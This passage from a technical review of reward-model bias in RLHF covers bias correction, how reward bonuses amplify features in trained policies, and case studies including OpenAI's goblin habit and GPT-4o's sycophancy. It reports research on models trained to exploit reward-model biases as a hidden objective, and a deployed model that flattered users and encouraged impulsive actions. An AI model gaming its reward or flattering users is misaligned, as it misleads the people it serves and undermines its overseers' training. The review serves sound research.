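For each feature a, they then find the direction C in which the activations change as that unit becomes more active, and subtract part of it from the weights:

w_new = w − λ · (w · C) / (C · C) · C

(They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) With λ = 1, this is the projection that Fein and colleagues used, except that it is applied to the weights and the direction is chosen differently. For each feature, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on 13,172 other Skywork pairs within a fixed limit.

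Using the direction C raised accuracy on the three benchmarks by 6.0 to 15.7 points, while using the direction that the autoencoder assigns to each feature raised it by only 0.4 to 0.6 points.

Finally, BiasReducer selects the features to correct for each new set of answers. It ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each correction would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. One version applies only the top-ranked correction, and the other combines several, up to four by default. The table gives average accuracy over five reward models. One comparison method, based on the earlier RRM approach, fine-tunes on extra pairs built from the existing data. The other fine-tunes on rewritten pairs for the same features, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

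| Method | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
| RRM-style fine-tuning | 56.8 | 37.6 | 71.6 |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten pairs | 54.5 | 37.0 | 70.5 |
| BiasReducer, one correction | 58.7 | 48.5 | 73.0 |
| BiasReducer, several corrections | 60.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |

The gains with several corrections are 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. BiasReducer has an advantage over the other methods because it selects its corrections using the benchmark's own answers and scores, though not the labels. Liu and colleagues also tried a single correction chosen only from the Skywork data, which is a fairer comparison. It gained 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points, beating both fine-tuning methods on the first two benchmarks and doing worse than both on JudgeBiasBench. Selection with only 200 answers per set agreed with the choice based on the full set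 in 97% of trials.

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is also the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues built this benchmark from 1,000 real comparisons in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. Always choosing the shorter answer would score 100%, and guessing would score 50%. The average of 50.8% after correction therefore shows that the models no longer strongly favour long, formatted answers on these pairs, but it doesn't show that they can tell which answer is better.

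One of the five, InternLM2-7B, had no such bias before the correction. Its score rose from 50.7% to 69.6%, which may mean that it became better at judging content or that it acquired a preference for short, plain answers. Testing it on matching pairs in which people preferred the longer answer would show which. RM-Bench-Hard can't distinguish these possibilities either, because its better answer always has the plainer style. The limit on lost accuracy in the Skywork data gives some protection against overcorrection, but a benchmark can't detect overcorrection if the bias always favors the wrong answer.

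Training a policy is a partial check. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models with GRPO, a simplified relative of PPO, using scores from RM-Mistral-7B before and after the correction. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the policies' answers from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | before training | 4.24 | 274 |
| | original | 4.29 | 331 |
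| | corrected | 4.53 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | before training | 3.85 | 301 |
| | original | 4.02 | 318 |
| | corrected | 4.01 | 291 |

With the original scores, Qwen3-4B's answers grew by 57 words with almost no gain in quality. With the corrected scores, they grew by 11 words and quality improved more. The corrected scores made Llama's answers slightly shorter than before training, and the answers were as good as with the original scores. The correction did not make either model's answers much shorter than before training, which a strong new preference for brevity probably would have done. However, RM-Mistral-7B started with a heavy bias towards long, formatted answers, so the result may not hold for a reward model that started out neutral, like InternLM2-7B.

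## How a bias passes into the trained language model

A reward model's bias reaches users only through the policy, so its effect on them depends on how often the policy uses the favoured feature. That frequency depends on how many points the reward model adds for the feature, how strong the KL penalty is, and how often the policy used the feature before training. In the simplest case, it can be calculated from these three quantities.

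### What a bonus does to the best policy

As noted earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), up to rescaling. Suppose a feature adds Δ points to every answer that has it, and the rest of the score is independent of the feature. Adding up the probabilities of all answers with the feature, and of all answers without it, gives

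odds after training = odds before training × e^(Δ/β)

where the odds of a feature with rate p are p / (1 − p). The rest of the score cancels because it multiplies both totals by the same factor.

Skywork-V2-8B gave triple spaces a bonus of about 0.4 points on one batch of political prompts. If a feature with a bonus of 0.4 appears in 2% of the starting answers, its odds start at 0.0204. At β = 0.1, the bonus multiplies those odds by e^4 = 54.6, to 1.11, which is a rate of 53%. At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by only 2.2, and the rate ends at about 4%. The table gives the same calculation for a common feature and a very rare one with the same bonus.

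| Rate before training | Rate at β = 0.5 | Rate at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 98% |
| 2% | 4% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.5% |

The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score is equivalent to halving β. With scores as close together as ArmoRM's, a developer would need a very small β for the scores to change the policy much.

The formula also connects the policy to the preference data. Suppose annotators prefer an answer with a feature to one without it at odds of k to 1, and the reward model learns exactly the matching bonus, Δ = ln k. The policy's odds of producing the feature then grow by a factor of k^(1/β). In the Skywork sample, annotators preferred structured answers at odds of 65.5 to 34.5, so k is about 1.9. The factor is 1.9 at β = 1, 3.6 at β = 0.5 and about 600 at β = 0.1. With a weak KL penalty, a mild majority preference can therefore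 lead the policy to produce the feature nearly every time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces the same path, from labels to reward model to policy, for preference shifts caused by the annotators' state.

Training can amplify a bias that looks weak or negative when averaged over prompts, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. Suppose the 2% feature gains 0.4 points on half the prompts and loses 0.6 on the other half. Its average bias strength is −0.1, but at β = 0.1 the best policy uses it in 53% of answers on the first half and in almost none on the second, which raises its overall rate from 2% to about 26%.

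Best-of-N has no β, but it has a hard ceiling. The feature can appear in the chosen answer only if at least one of the N samples has it, so its rate can't exceed

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 2% of answers have the feature and N = 64, the chance that at least one sampled answer has it is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. Selection can reach this ceiling only if the reward model always scores an answer with the feature highest when there is one. A bonus of 0.4 points is much too small for that if the rest of the score varies a lot. For example, if the rest of the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, best-of-64 raises the feature's rate from 2% to only about 5%.

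A feature that the policy almost never writes usually stays rare, though in theory a large bonus could make it common. Suppose the policy put triple spaces in one in a million answers about politics. In Wang and colleagues' final test, the spaces earned about 1.2 points on such prompts, and at β = 0.1 the formula gives a final rate of 14%. But the formula describes the best possible policy, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy has written. A sample of 60,000 answers would have about a 6% chance of including even one with triple spaces. An edited pair can therefore easily reveal a bias that training never reinforces.

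### Over-optimisation

Researchers studied the general problem of training too hard on an imperfect score before they studied particular biases. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers because they needed far more preference labels than people could supply. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models with reinforcement learning or best-of-N. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

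For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score follows a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d(a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is always about 2.7 times as far from the start. The constants depend on the reward model's size and on how much data it was trained on, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of data.

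DPO has no separate reward model to over-optimise, but it produces a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that the same formula fitted DPO and related methods well. Smaller policies, and policies kept close to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

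These curves measure overall quality, so they don't show which features the policy picked up during training. A policy can use a favoured format more and more while its answers are still improving, so a developer who waits for quality to fall will notice the bias late.

### Policies trained on planted reward models

Zhang and colleagues trained policies on the reward models in which they had planted preferences for bold and lists. They started with offline DPO, in which the starting model writes all the answers before training begins. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst of each five. They did this with four reward models: one with a planted preference for bold, one for lists, one for both, and one for neither. All four policies used more bold and more lists than Llama had before training,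 and the increase was larger for the formats the reward model had learned to favour.

Best-of-N moved the rates in the same direction. With the reward model that had both planted preferences, bold rose from 42.8% of answers to 51.9% as N grew, and lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest, because always choosing a bold answer when one was available would have raised bold to 89% with just four samples. Most choices therefore depended on something other than format, even though this reward model preferred the bold version in 83% of edited pairs.

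Zhang and colleagues then compared offline DPO with two online methods, PPO and iterative DPO. In online methods, the policy keeps generating new answers during training and the reward model keeps scoring them. Iterative DPO ran in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with new answers from the latest policy in each round. They used the reward model with both planted preferences and started from Llama-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3 by Dong and colleagues that rarely uses bold. The last two rows of the table show public models that other groups trained from the same starting point, using reward models without planted pairs. The win rate is from AlpacaEval and is adjusted for length.

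| Policy | Bold (%) | Lists (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 27.0 | 10.2 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 |
| Public iterative DPO (RLHFlow) | 41.5 | 48.7 | 31.3 |
| Public PPO (OpenRLHF) | 7.9 | 57.4 | 33.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods amplify format biases more than offline DPO does. For bold text, the difference is large with both online methods, PPO and iterative DPO. For lists, it is clear only with iterative DPO. PPO's 46.9% is so close to offline DPO's 44.8% that chance could explain the gap on test sets of 805 or 2,000 prompts.

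A likely reason for the difference in bold is that it rarely appears in the answers used for offline DPO. If the starting model uses bold in 0.37% of its answers to every prompt, only about 1.8% of prompts have a bold answer among the five samples, so the reward model's preference for bold can rarely decide a pair. Once the policy uses bold in 4.2% of answers, 19% of prompts have one, so the preference can affect about ten times as many pairs in a second round of sampling. Lists appeared in 27% of answers from the start, so offline DPO already had plenty of pairs to learn from, which would explain why going online added less for lists. This explanation also fits the result that one round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as offline DPO on 60,000, which suggests that more answers from the same starting model add little.

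But the online methods also had a weaker KL penalty. The PPO run began with a coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. In iterative DPO, each round measured the policy's distance from the previous round's policy instead of from the original one. If every round reached its best policy, three rounds would multiply each answer's probability by e^(score/β) three times, equivalent to a single round at β/3. The real runs fell well short of this. Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold by about 12, and three such rounds would have taken bold to 86%, but the actual figure was 26.9%. Still, running offline DPO with a third of the penalty would help show how much of the extra bias comes from training on fresh answers and how much from the weaker penalty.

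The two public models suggest that this result doesn't require a planted preference. RLHFlow's model went from using bold in 0.37% of its answers to 41.5%. The policies trained on the reward model with the planted preference started at the same rate, but none reached 41.5%. RLHFlow's reward model had learned from a larger set of ordinary preference data.

Win rates rose along with the use of these formats in every run, from 10.2% to 33.1% after three rounds of iterative DPO. Some of that increase may come from the same bias in the judge. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare answers, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 89.5% of the edited pairs. The adjustment for length doesn't remove a preference for bold. The policies probably did improve, but this benchmark can't separate that improvement from the effect of the formatting.

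### When the reward model doesn't favour the feature

The reward model without planted pairs scored the version with a list higher in 51% of edited pairs, so it had practically no preference for lists. Yet DPO and best-of-N on its scores both produced more lists. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that deleting formatted examples from the training data isn't enough to remove the bias. The increase could also occur without any bias in the reward model. Llama may use lists in answers that contain more information, and a reward model that favours complete answers will then favour answers with lists.

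The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the rest of the score is independent of the feature. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the result without that assumption. Write w for e^(score/β), and average it over the starting policy's answers to a prompt. The change in the feature's rate is then

p(1 − p) × (average w with the feature − average w without it) / (average w overall)

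When the penalty is strong, so that the policy moves only a little, this is roughly

p(1 − p) × (average score with the feature − average score without it) / β

These averages cover answers that the policy writes, which differ in many ways besides the feature. Suppose a reward model takes off 1 point for a certain word, but the policy's answers with that word are better in other ways that earn them 3 points. Answers with the word then score 2 points higher on average, so training makes the word more common, even though edited pairs would show the 1-point penalty.

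The factor p(1 − p) also explains why common features change most in percentage points. It is 0.25 for a feature that appears in half of all answers and 0.02 for one that appears in 2%. In Zhang and colleagues' offline DPO run, the share of answers with lists rose by 18 percentage points and the share with bold by only 4, although the odds of bold grew much faster.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy to test this case. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of answers to prompts containing the phrase "can you". One kind was accurate and safe and used the word "AI" in nearly every sentence, whatever the topic. The other didn't mention AI and told the user to do something harmful without any warning. The resulting policy used "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

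They then ran the usual procedure on it. The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers became training pairs. Only the preferred answer contained the keyword in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so a preference for the word itself doesn't explain this imbalance. Human annotators produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% to 1.3%, in a check on about 1,000 prompts.

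A reward model trained on these pairs scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of edited pairs. PPO on its scores and DPO on the pairs themselves each raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19.4% to 100%, while best-of-16 raised it to 60%. So far this is the confounding described earlier for length and completeness, in which annotators with sound judgement produce a biased reward model.

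The more surprising result came when Hahm and colleagues ran best-of-N on the same policy with four public reward models that had never seen this data. These included Skywork-V2-8B and SARM, which has a built-in sparse autoencoder. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from edited pairs and the last from the policy's own answers. Both score gaps are the average score with the keyword minus the average without it.

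| Reward model | Chose the version with "AI" (%) | Gap on edited pairs | Gap on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | 24.2 | −4.52 | +31.06 |
| SARM | 13.8 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9 | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3 | −0.36 | +1.02 |

All four reward models penalised the keyword on edited pairs, yet each made it more common as N grew. The increase is more striking because these models, which Hahm and colleagues call unbiased, are biased against the word by the stricter norm of 50%. The exact values in the last column deserve little weight because it pools answers to different prompts, whose scores have no common baseline. The rise in the keyword doesn't depend on that column, since best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt.

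Two further policies tested whether the link with quality is the cause. In one, the answers with "AI" were only slightly better than the others, and best-of-16 raised the keyword's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. In the other, both kinds of answer were about equally good, and the keyword didn't become more common. The phrase "can you" didn't matter either, since a policy trained to link the keyword with quality on all prompts went from 45.4% to 97.2% with best-of-16 and was close to the ceiling at every N.

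Hahm and colleagues also tested the opposite case, a biased reward model with an ordinary policy. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations and used best-of-N with SARM to confirm that better answers from these policies didn't contain "AI" more often. They then trained the policies with PPO, using reward models that had learned from the biased pairs. At the checkpoint with the best answers, the keyword's frequency had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. The Llama increase could be due to chance if they measured it on 500 prompts, as in their main tests. Both increases are far smaller than the rise to 100% in the policy that linked the keyword with quality, although differences in the models and the choice of checkpoint may explain part of the gap.

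A small share of such pairs can bias a reward model. When Hahm and colleagues mixed them into ordinary preference data at a share of 5%, best-of-N increased the keyword's use about as much as it did with the full biased dataset. Zhang and colleagues needed less than 1%, probably because their planted pairs differed only in format, while the answers in Hahm and colleagues' pairs also differed in quality.

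The main weakness of this work is that the policy is artificial. Few language models choose between a careful answer about AI and a reckless one about something else. Hahm and colleagues say it remains open whether such a link arises in normal training. A weak link seems quite plausible for format, though, because people and language models both tend to use lists when they have several things to say. The unplanted reward model's effect on lists is what one would expect from such a link. A simple check would be to remove the list markup from all of Llama's answers to the same prompt and then score them. If the answers that originally had lists still scored higher, their content would explain at least part of the increase.

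### Why correcting the reward model may not be enough

If a feature spreads because it comes with better answers, removing the reward model's preference for that feature can't stop the spread. Hahm and colleagues tried three methods designed to make reward models more robust. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, InfoRM limits how much information about an answer the score can use, and RRM adds training pairs in which the losing answer belongs to a different prompt. The table shows the results of using PPO to train the policy that linked "AI" with quality. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answer to one from before training.

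| Reward model | Highest keyword rate (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100 | over 90 |
| RRM | 67 | 70 |
| InfoRM | 59 | 64 |

The methods that limited use of the keyword also limited the improvement in quality. This was almost unavoidable in this setup, because nearly all the good answers the policy could write contained the word. All three reward models also still favoured "AI" on edited pairs, so these results don't show what would happen with a fully corrected reward model. The four public models are closer to fully corrected, and they didn't prevent the increase in keyword use either.

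Repeating the whole procedure worked somewhat better at limiting the keyword. Hahm and colleagues collected new pairs from the trained policy, added them to the data, trained a new reward model and started PPO again from the original policy. By the fifth round, the keyword spread much more slowly, but the answers also improved more slowly than in earlier rounds. Both answers contained "AI" in 65% of the pairs by then, up from 3% at the start, and such pairs don't train the reward model to favour the word.

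The policy lacks good answers without the keyword. A developer could supply some before reinforcement learning, for instance by having a rewriter remove the word from the policy's best answers and then fine-tuning the policy on the results. The keyword didn't spread in the condition where answers with and without it were equally good, which suggests that such fine-tuning would help. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a policy that already has the link.

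Correcting one feature can also move the problem to another, as with OffsetBias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) suggests this happens because preference data often can't separate a spurious feature from a relevant one that occurs alongside it. Penalising one feature may then shift the reward to a correlated one. For example, if long answers also tend to have headings, penalising length alone could lead a policy to write shorter answers with more headings. The paper warns that removing a bias, moving it and overcorrecting it can all look the same in an audit.

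### Biases learned from descriptions of reward models

In all the cases so far, a reward model's scores or rankings favoured answers with the feature, either because of the feature itself or because of something that came with it. A policy can also pick up a bias that its training never rewarded. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and found that it exploited the others too.

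Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the model and data. Many of the 52 biases apply only to one topic or language, which makes them conditional biases. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, quote a number of them, and the replication gives others. According to the documents, reward models

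- rate recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it makes no sense
- penalise English loanwords in answers in Hindi
- rate answers in Spanish higher when they contain a colour word
- prefer answers that give a chemical element's atomic number in brackets
- penalise health answers that encourage the user to see a doctor.

The documents attribute the biases to a fictitious study from Oxford, and no real reward model was involved. The first stage of training taught Llama to predict this text, just as a language model learns to predict web pages during pretraining.

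The second stage used DPO. For each prompt, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled six answers, four with an instruction to maximise the reward model's score and the opening lines of a plan to exploit its biases, and two with neither. A language model then scored each answer by counting the listed biases that applied to the prompt and appeared in the answer. DPO trained on the two highest-scoring answers against the two lowest. The researchers used the instruction and the plan only to vary the answers, and they left the plan out of the training pairs.

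The researchers held out five biases, including the one about Spanish colour words, and removed any training example that seemed relevant to them. They then tested the model on 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five from training and the five held-out ones. DPO made the model exploit both groups more often than after the first stage. For example, it added colour words to Spanish answers more often, although DPO had rewarded other habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

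Plain fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers, by contrast, raised the trained biases but lowered the held-out ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias was relevant but didn't appear in the answer. Plain fine-tuning would teach the model to copy such answers, including the absence of the bias. DPO uses only the difference between two answers, so the model learns nothing about a held-out bias from a pair in which neither answer contains it. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by improving the filter.

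The held-out biases could have grown for at least two reasons. DPO may have taught the model to do whatever reward models are said to like, or it may have taught the model something narrower, to act on the odd claims in this set of documents. To distinguish between these explanations, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model several news articles, then asked a question about an unrelated article. One of the news articles mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. If the model learned to follow the preferences of reward models in particular, it should adopt their preferences more than other people's.

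Llama did so only slightly more, and the margins of error largely overlapped. When the experiment was run with Claude Haiku, the difference between the two grew by 11 percentage points over training. So there is some evidence of a general tendency to follow reward models' preferences, but the evidence from the public replication is weak, and the narrower explanation fits those results just as well.

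Either way, the finding depends on a training stage that rewarded dozens of listed biases on purpose. Ordinary preference training rewards a handful by accident, and the web pages that describe them make up a tiny part of a language model's training data. A test closer to ordinary training would start with two copies of a model and train one on documents about a bias that a real reward model doesn't have. Both copies would then get the same ordinary training with that reward model. If only the copy trained on the documents began to show the bias, the documents would be the cause, and a developer would find no source for the bias in the preference data or the reward model's scores.

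## Evidence from deployed systems

After ChatGPT started mentioning goblins, OpenAI found that one of its rewards was a source of the habit. A company that runs a chatbot can measure how often a habit appears in real conversations and trace it through several generations of training, which no laboratory experiment has done. But only the company has the records, so outsiders mostly depend on what it publishes.

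### How OpenAI noticed the goblins

OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common "goblin" was before the launch. The company did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

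The words became more common again with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases users reported, such as "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". This time OpenAI compared the personalities users could choose for the chatbot. The system prompt for the "Nerdy" personality, a set of instructions given to the model before the conversation, called for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

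Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses accounted for 33.3% of mentions. Per response, the ratio is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as all other responses did.

The reward may not explain all of that difference. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about games and fantasy, and a prompt that asks for playful language would produce some mentions of goblins without any special training. OpenAI could separate these influences by giving the Nerdy prompt and the same questions to a version of the model from before the Nerdy training.

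### What the audit compared

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but there must have been at least 21, because 76.2% is 16 out of 21 and no smaller number of datasets gives that percentage. If creature words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, at least 16 out of 21 would be positive only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Searching through many rewards would make one such result more likely by luck, but this reward belonged to the personality where OpenAI had already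 found most of the goblin mentions.

Like skew, the percentage doesn't show how much mentioning a goblin added to the reward. Without knowing the size of that gain and the strength of the KL penalty, nobody can calculate whether the reward was large enough to explain the rise.

The comparison is also confounded because the answers differ in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout than one that doesn't, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. The reward could have worked as intended, with no preference for creatures, and still have scored the goblin answers higher. To help separate the two explanations, OpenAI could have a rewriter replace "a config goblin" with an equally playful phrase that involves no creature, then score both versions.

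The distinction matters a lot for a repair, though it may not matter for the policy, since a word can also spread by appearing in better answers, as it did for Hahm and colleagues. If the reward favours a general style, penalising "goblin" will encourage the policy to use other words that fit the style. OpenAI later found that the model also overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate. This suggests a preference for a certain kind of metaphor more than for one or two words.

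OpenAI also doesn't say what produced the reward. It may have been a reward model trained on preferences, or an LLM judge with instructions describing the Nerdy personality. Mother Jones attributes the rewards to rankings by human evaluators, which OpenAI's post does not confirm. A trained reward model could have learned the preference from its data, which the developer would then need to change. With an LLM judge, the developer would start by rewriting the instructions. The case is good evidence that a biased reward can affect what users see, but the reward may not have come from a trained reward model.

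### From one personality to all the others

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also became more common without it. It tracked how often goblins appeared with and without the prompt during training and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 3% to 9%, the rate without it might have tripled from 0.04% to 0.12%.

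OpenAI's conclusion that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if another reward favoured creature words with every prompt. Under the exponential formula, equal bonuses multiply the odds of a rare word by the same factor, however rare it was initially. The clearest test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and see whether mentions of goblins still increased, but OpenAI doesn't report such a run.

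Experiments on smaller models show that a habit trained with one system prompt can transfer to others, depending on the prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers that always included the word "goblin". They trained a separate copy of each model with each of 15 system prompts, then tested every copy with the other prompts. The Llama copy trained with "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% with others.

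When the training prompt described a "Playful Mentor", much like OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly did not spread to other prompts. Its rate with the training prompt was 61.9 percentage points higher than its average rate with the others. Zhao and colleagues propose that a habit spreads further if the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default. They measured that closeness from the model's activations before training. Across all the prompts and four habits, habits spread less when the distance from the default was greater (an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

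This result is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, even though it seems to count against it. OpenAI's model also kept the habit mostly to its Nerdy answers, which mention goblins 78 times as often as its other answers. ChatGPT has so much traffic that even a slight spread of the habit to the other 97.5% of responses produces many mentions of goblins. The experiments also taught the habit from examples, whereas OpenAI's model learned it from rewards, and habits learned that way may spread differently.

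Earlier training on a habit can make it spread more across prompts. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without any system prompt, then continued the training with other prompts, the average gap in goblin mentions between the training prompt and the rest shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. This is partly expected because the first stage taught the habit everywhere, but the second stage also raised the rate about equally across prompts. If ChatGPT already mentioned goblins sometimes by default, rewarding more mentions in one personality could have had a similar effect.

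They also tested a way to stop the habit from spreading to other prompts. While training Qwen with the "helpful assistant" prompt, they penalised changes in how it answered with no system prompt. The goblin rate with other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate with the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. A developer who wants one eccentric personality could use such a penalty to keep its habits out of the others, though nobody has reported trying it on the Nerdy reward.

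### GPT-5.5 and the feedback loop

The rate of creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This shows that the personality was responsible for many of the mentions users saw. This change doesn't test the reward, because OpenAI had removed a prompt and had not yet retrained the model.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used words like "goblin" more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. A reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, so the next model mentions goblins more often even before it receives any reward for doing so.

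OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This supports the loop, but the company doesn't say how many examples it found or how many came from earlier models. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so a simpler explanation is that its training still included the Nerdy reward, even though users never got the personality. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did. Training two copies of a model, one with the creature examples and one without, would show how much the data contributed.

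Such a loop would limit what a test of the current reward model can establish. Even if the reward were neutral, the policy would still have the habit, because it learned the words from a previous model's answers. An experiment that trains one policy from one starting point can't reveal the loop, which takes at least two generations of models.

OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, where employees noticed the goblins at once, it added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often a model trained after these changes mentions goblins, and no such figure seems to be public. Even if goblins became rarer, it would be hard to tell whether removing the reward or filtering the data was responsible.

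Researchers can study repairs more cleanly by planting the habit themselves. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses DPO to train a policy on preference data whose answers each contain three to six goblin metaphors. A language model checks the policy's answers for the habit before and after the repair. The planted habit is much more obvious than an occasional "little goblin", though, so a repair that removes it might not work on ChatGPT.

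### When several rewards are combined

In an earlier failure, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models on many reward signals with different weights. The update it discusses added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users. Such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this reward and the other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

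Changing the weights on two rewards could make their combination favor flattery even if neither reward changes. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for flattery and the user-feedback reward adds 2. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery lowers an answer's combined score by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, it raises the score by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the best policy's odds of flattering would fall by a factor of about 55 in the first case and rise by a factor of about 7 in the second. Testing each reward separately before and after the update would give identical results, so a tester would have to score edited pairs with the combined reward to detect the change.

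OpenAI tested the changes individually, and each looked beneficial. The combined update also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required before release measured sycophancy. A small group of trial users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The trial was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, a model trained to earn them will do well on that measure by flattering users. An LLM judge that shares the reward model's bias creates the same problem, but here the bias comes from users.

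OpenAI removed the whole update when it restored the old version, so the rollback couldn't be used to tell which part had caused the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and hasn't published results from training without the feedback reward.

OpenAI's two accounts also leave some doubt about how new its use of feedback was. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to shape its models, and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account describes an additional reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had used such a reward. The accounts could both be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the data differently,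 but outsiders can't check whether it had.

### How much style affects real votes

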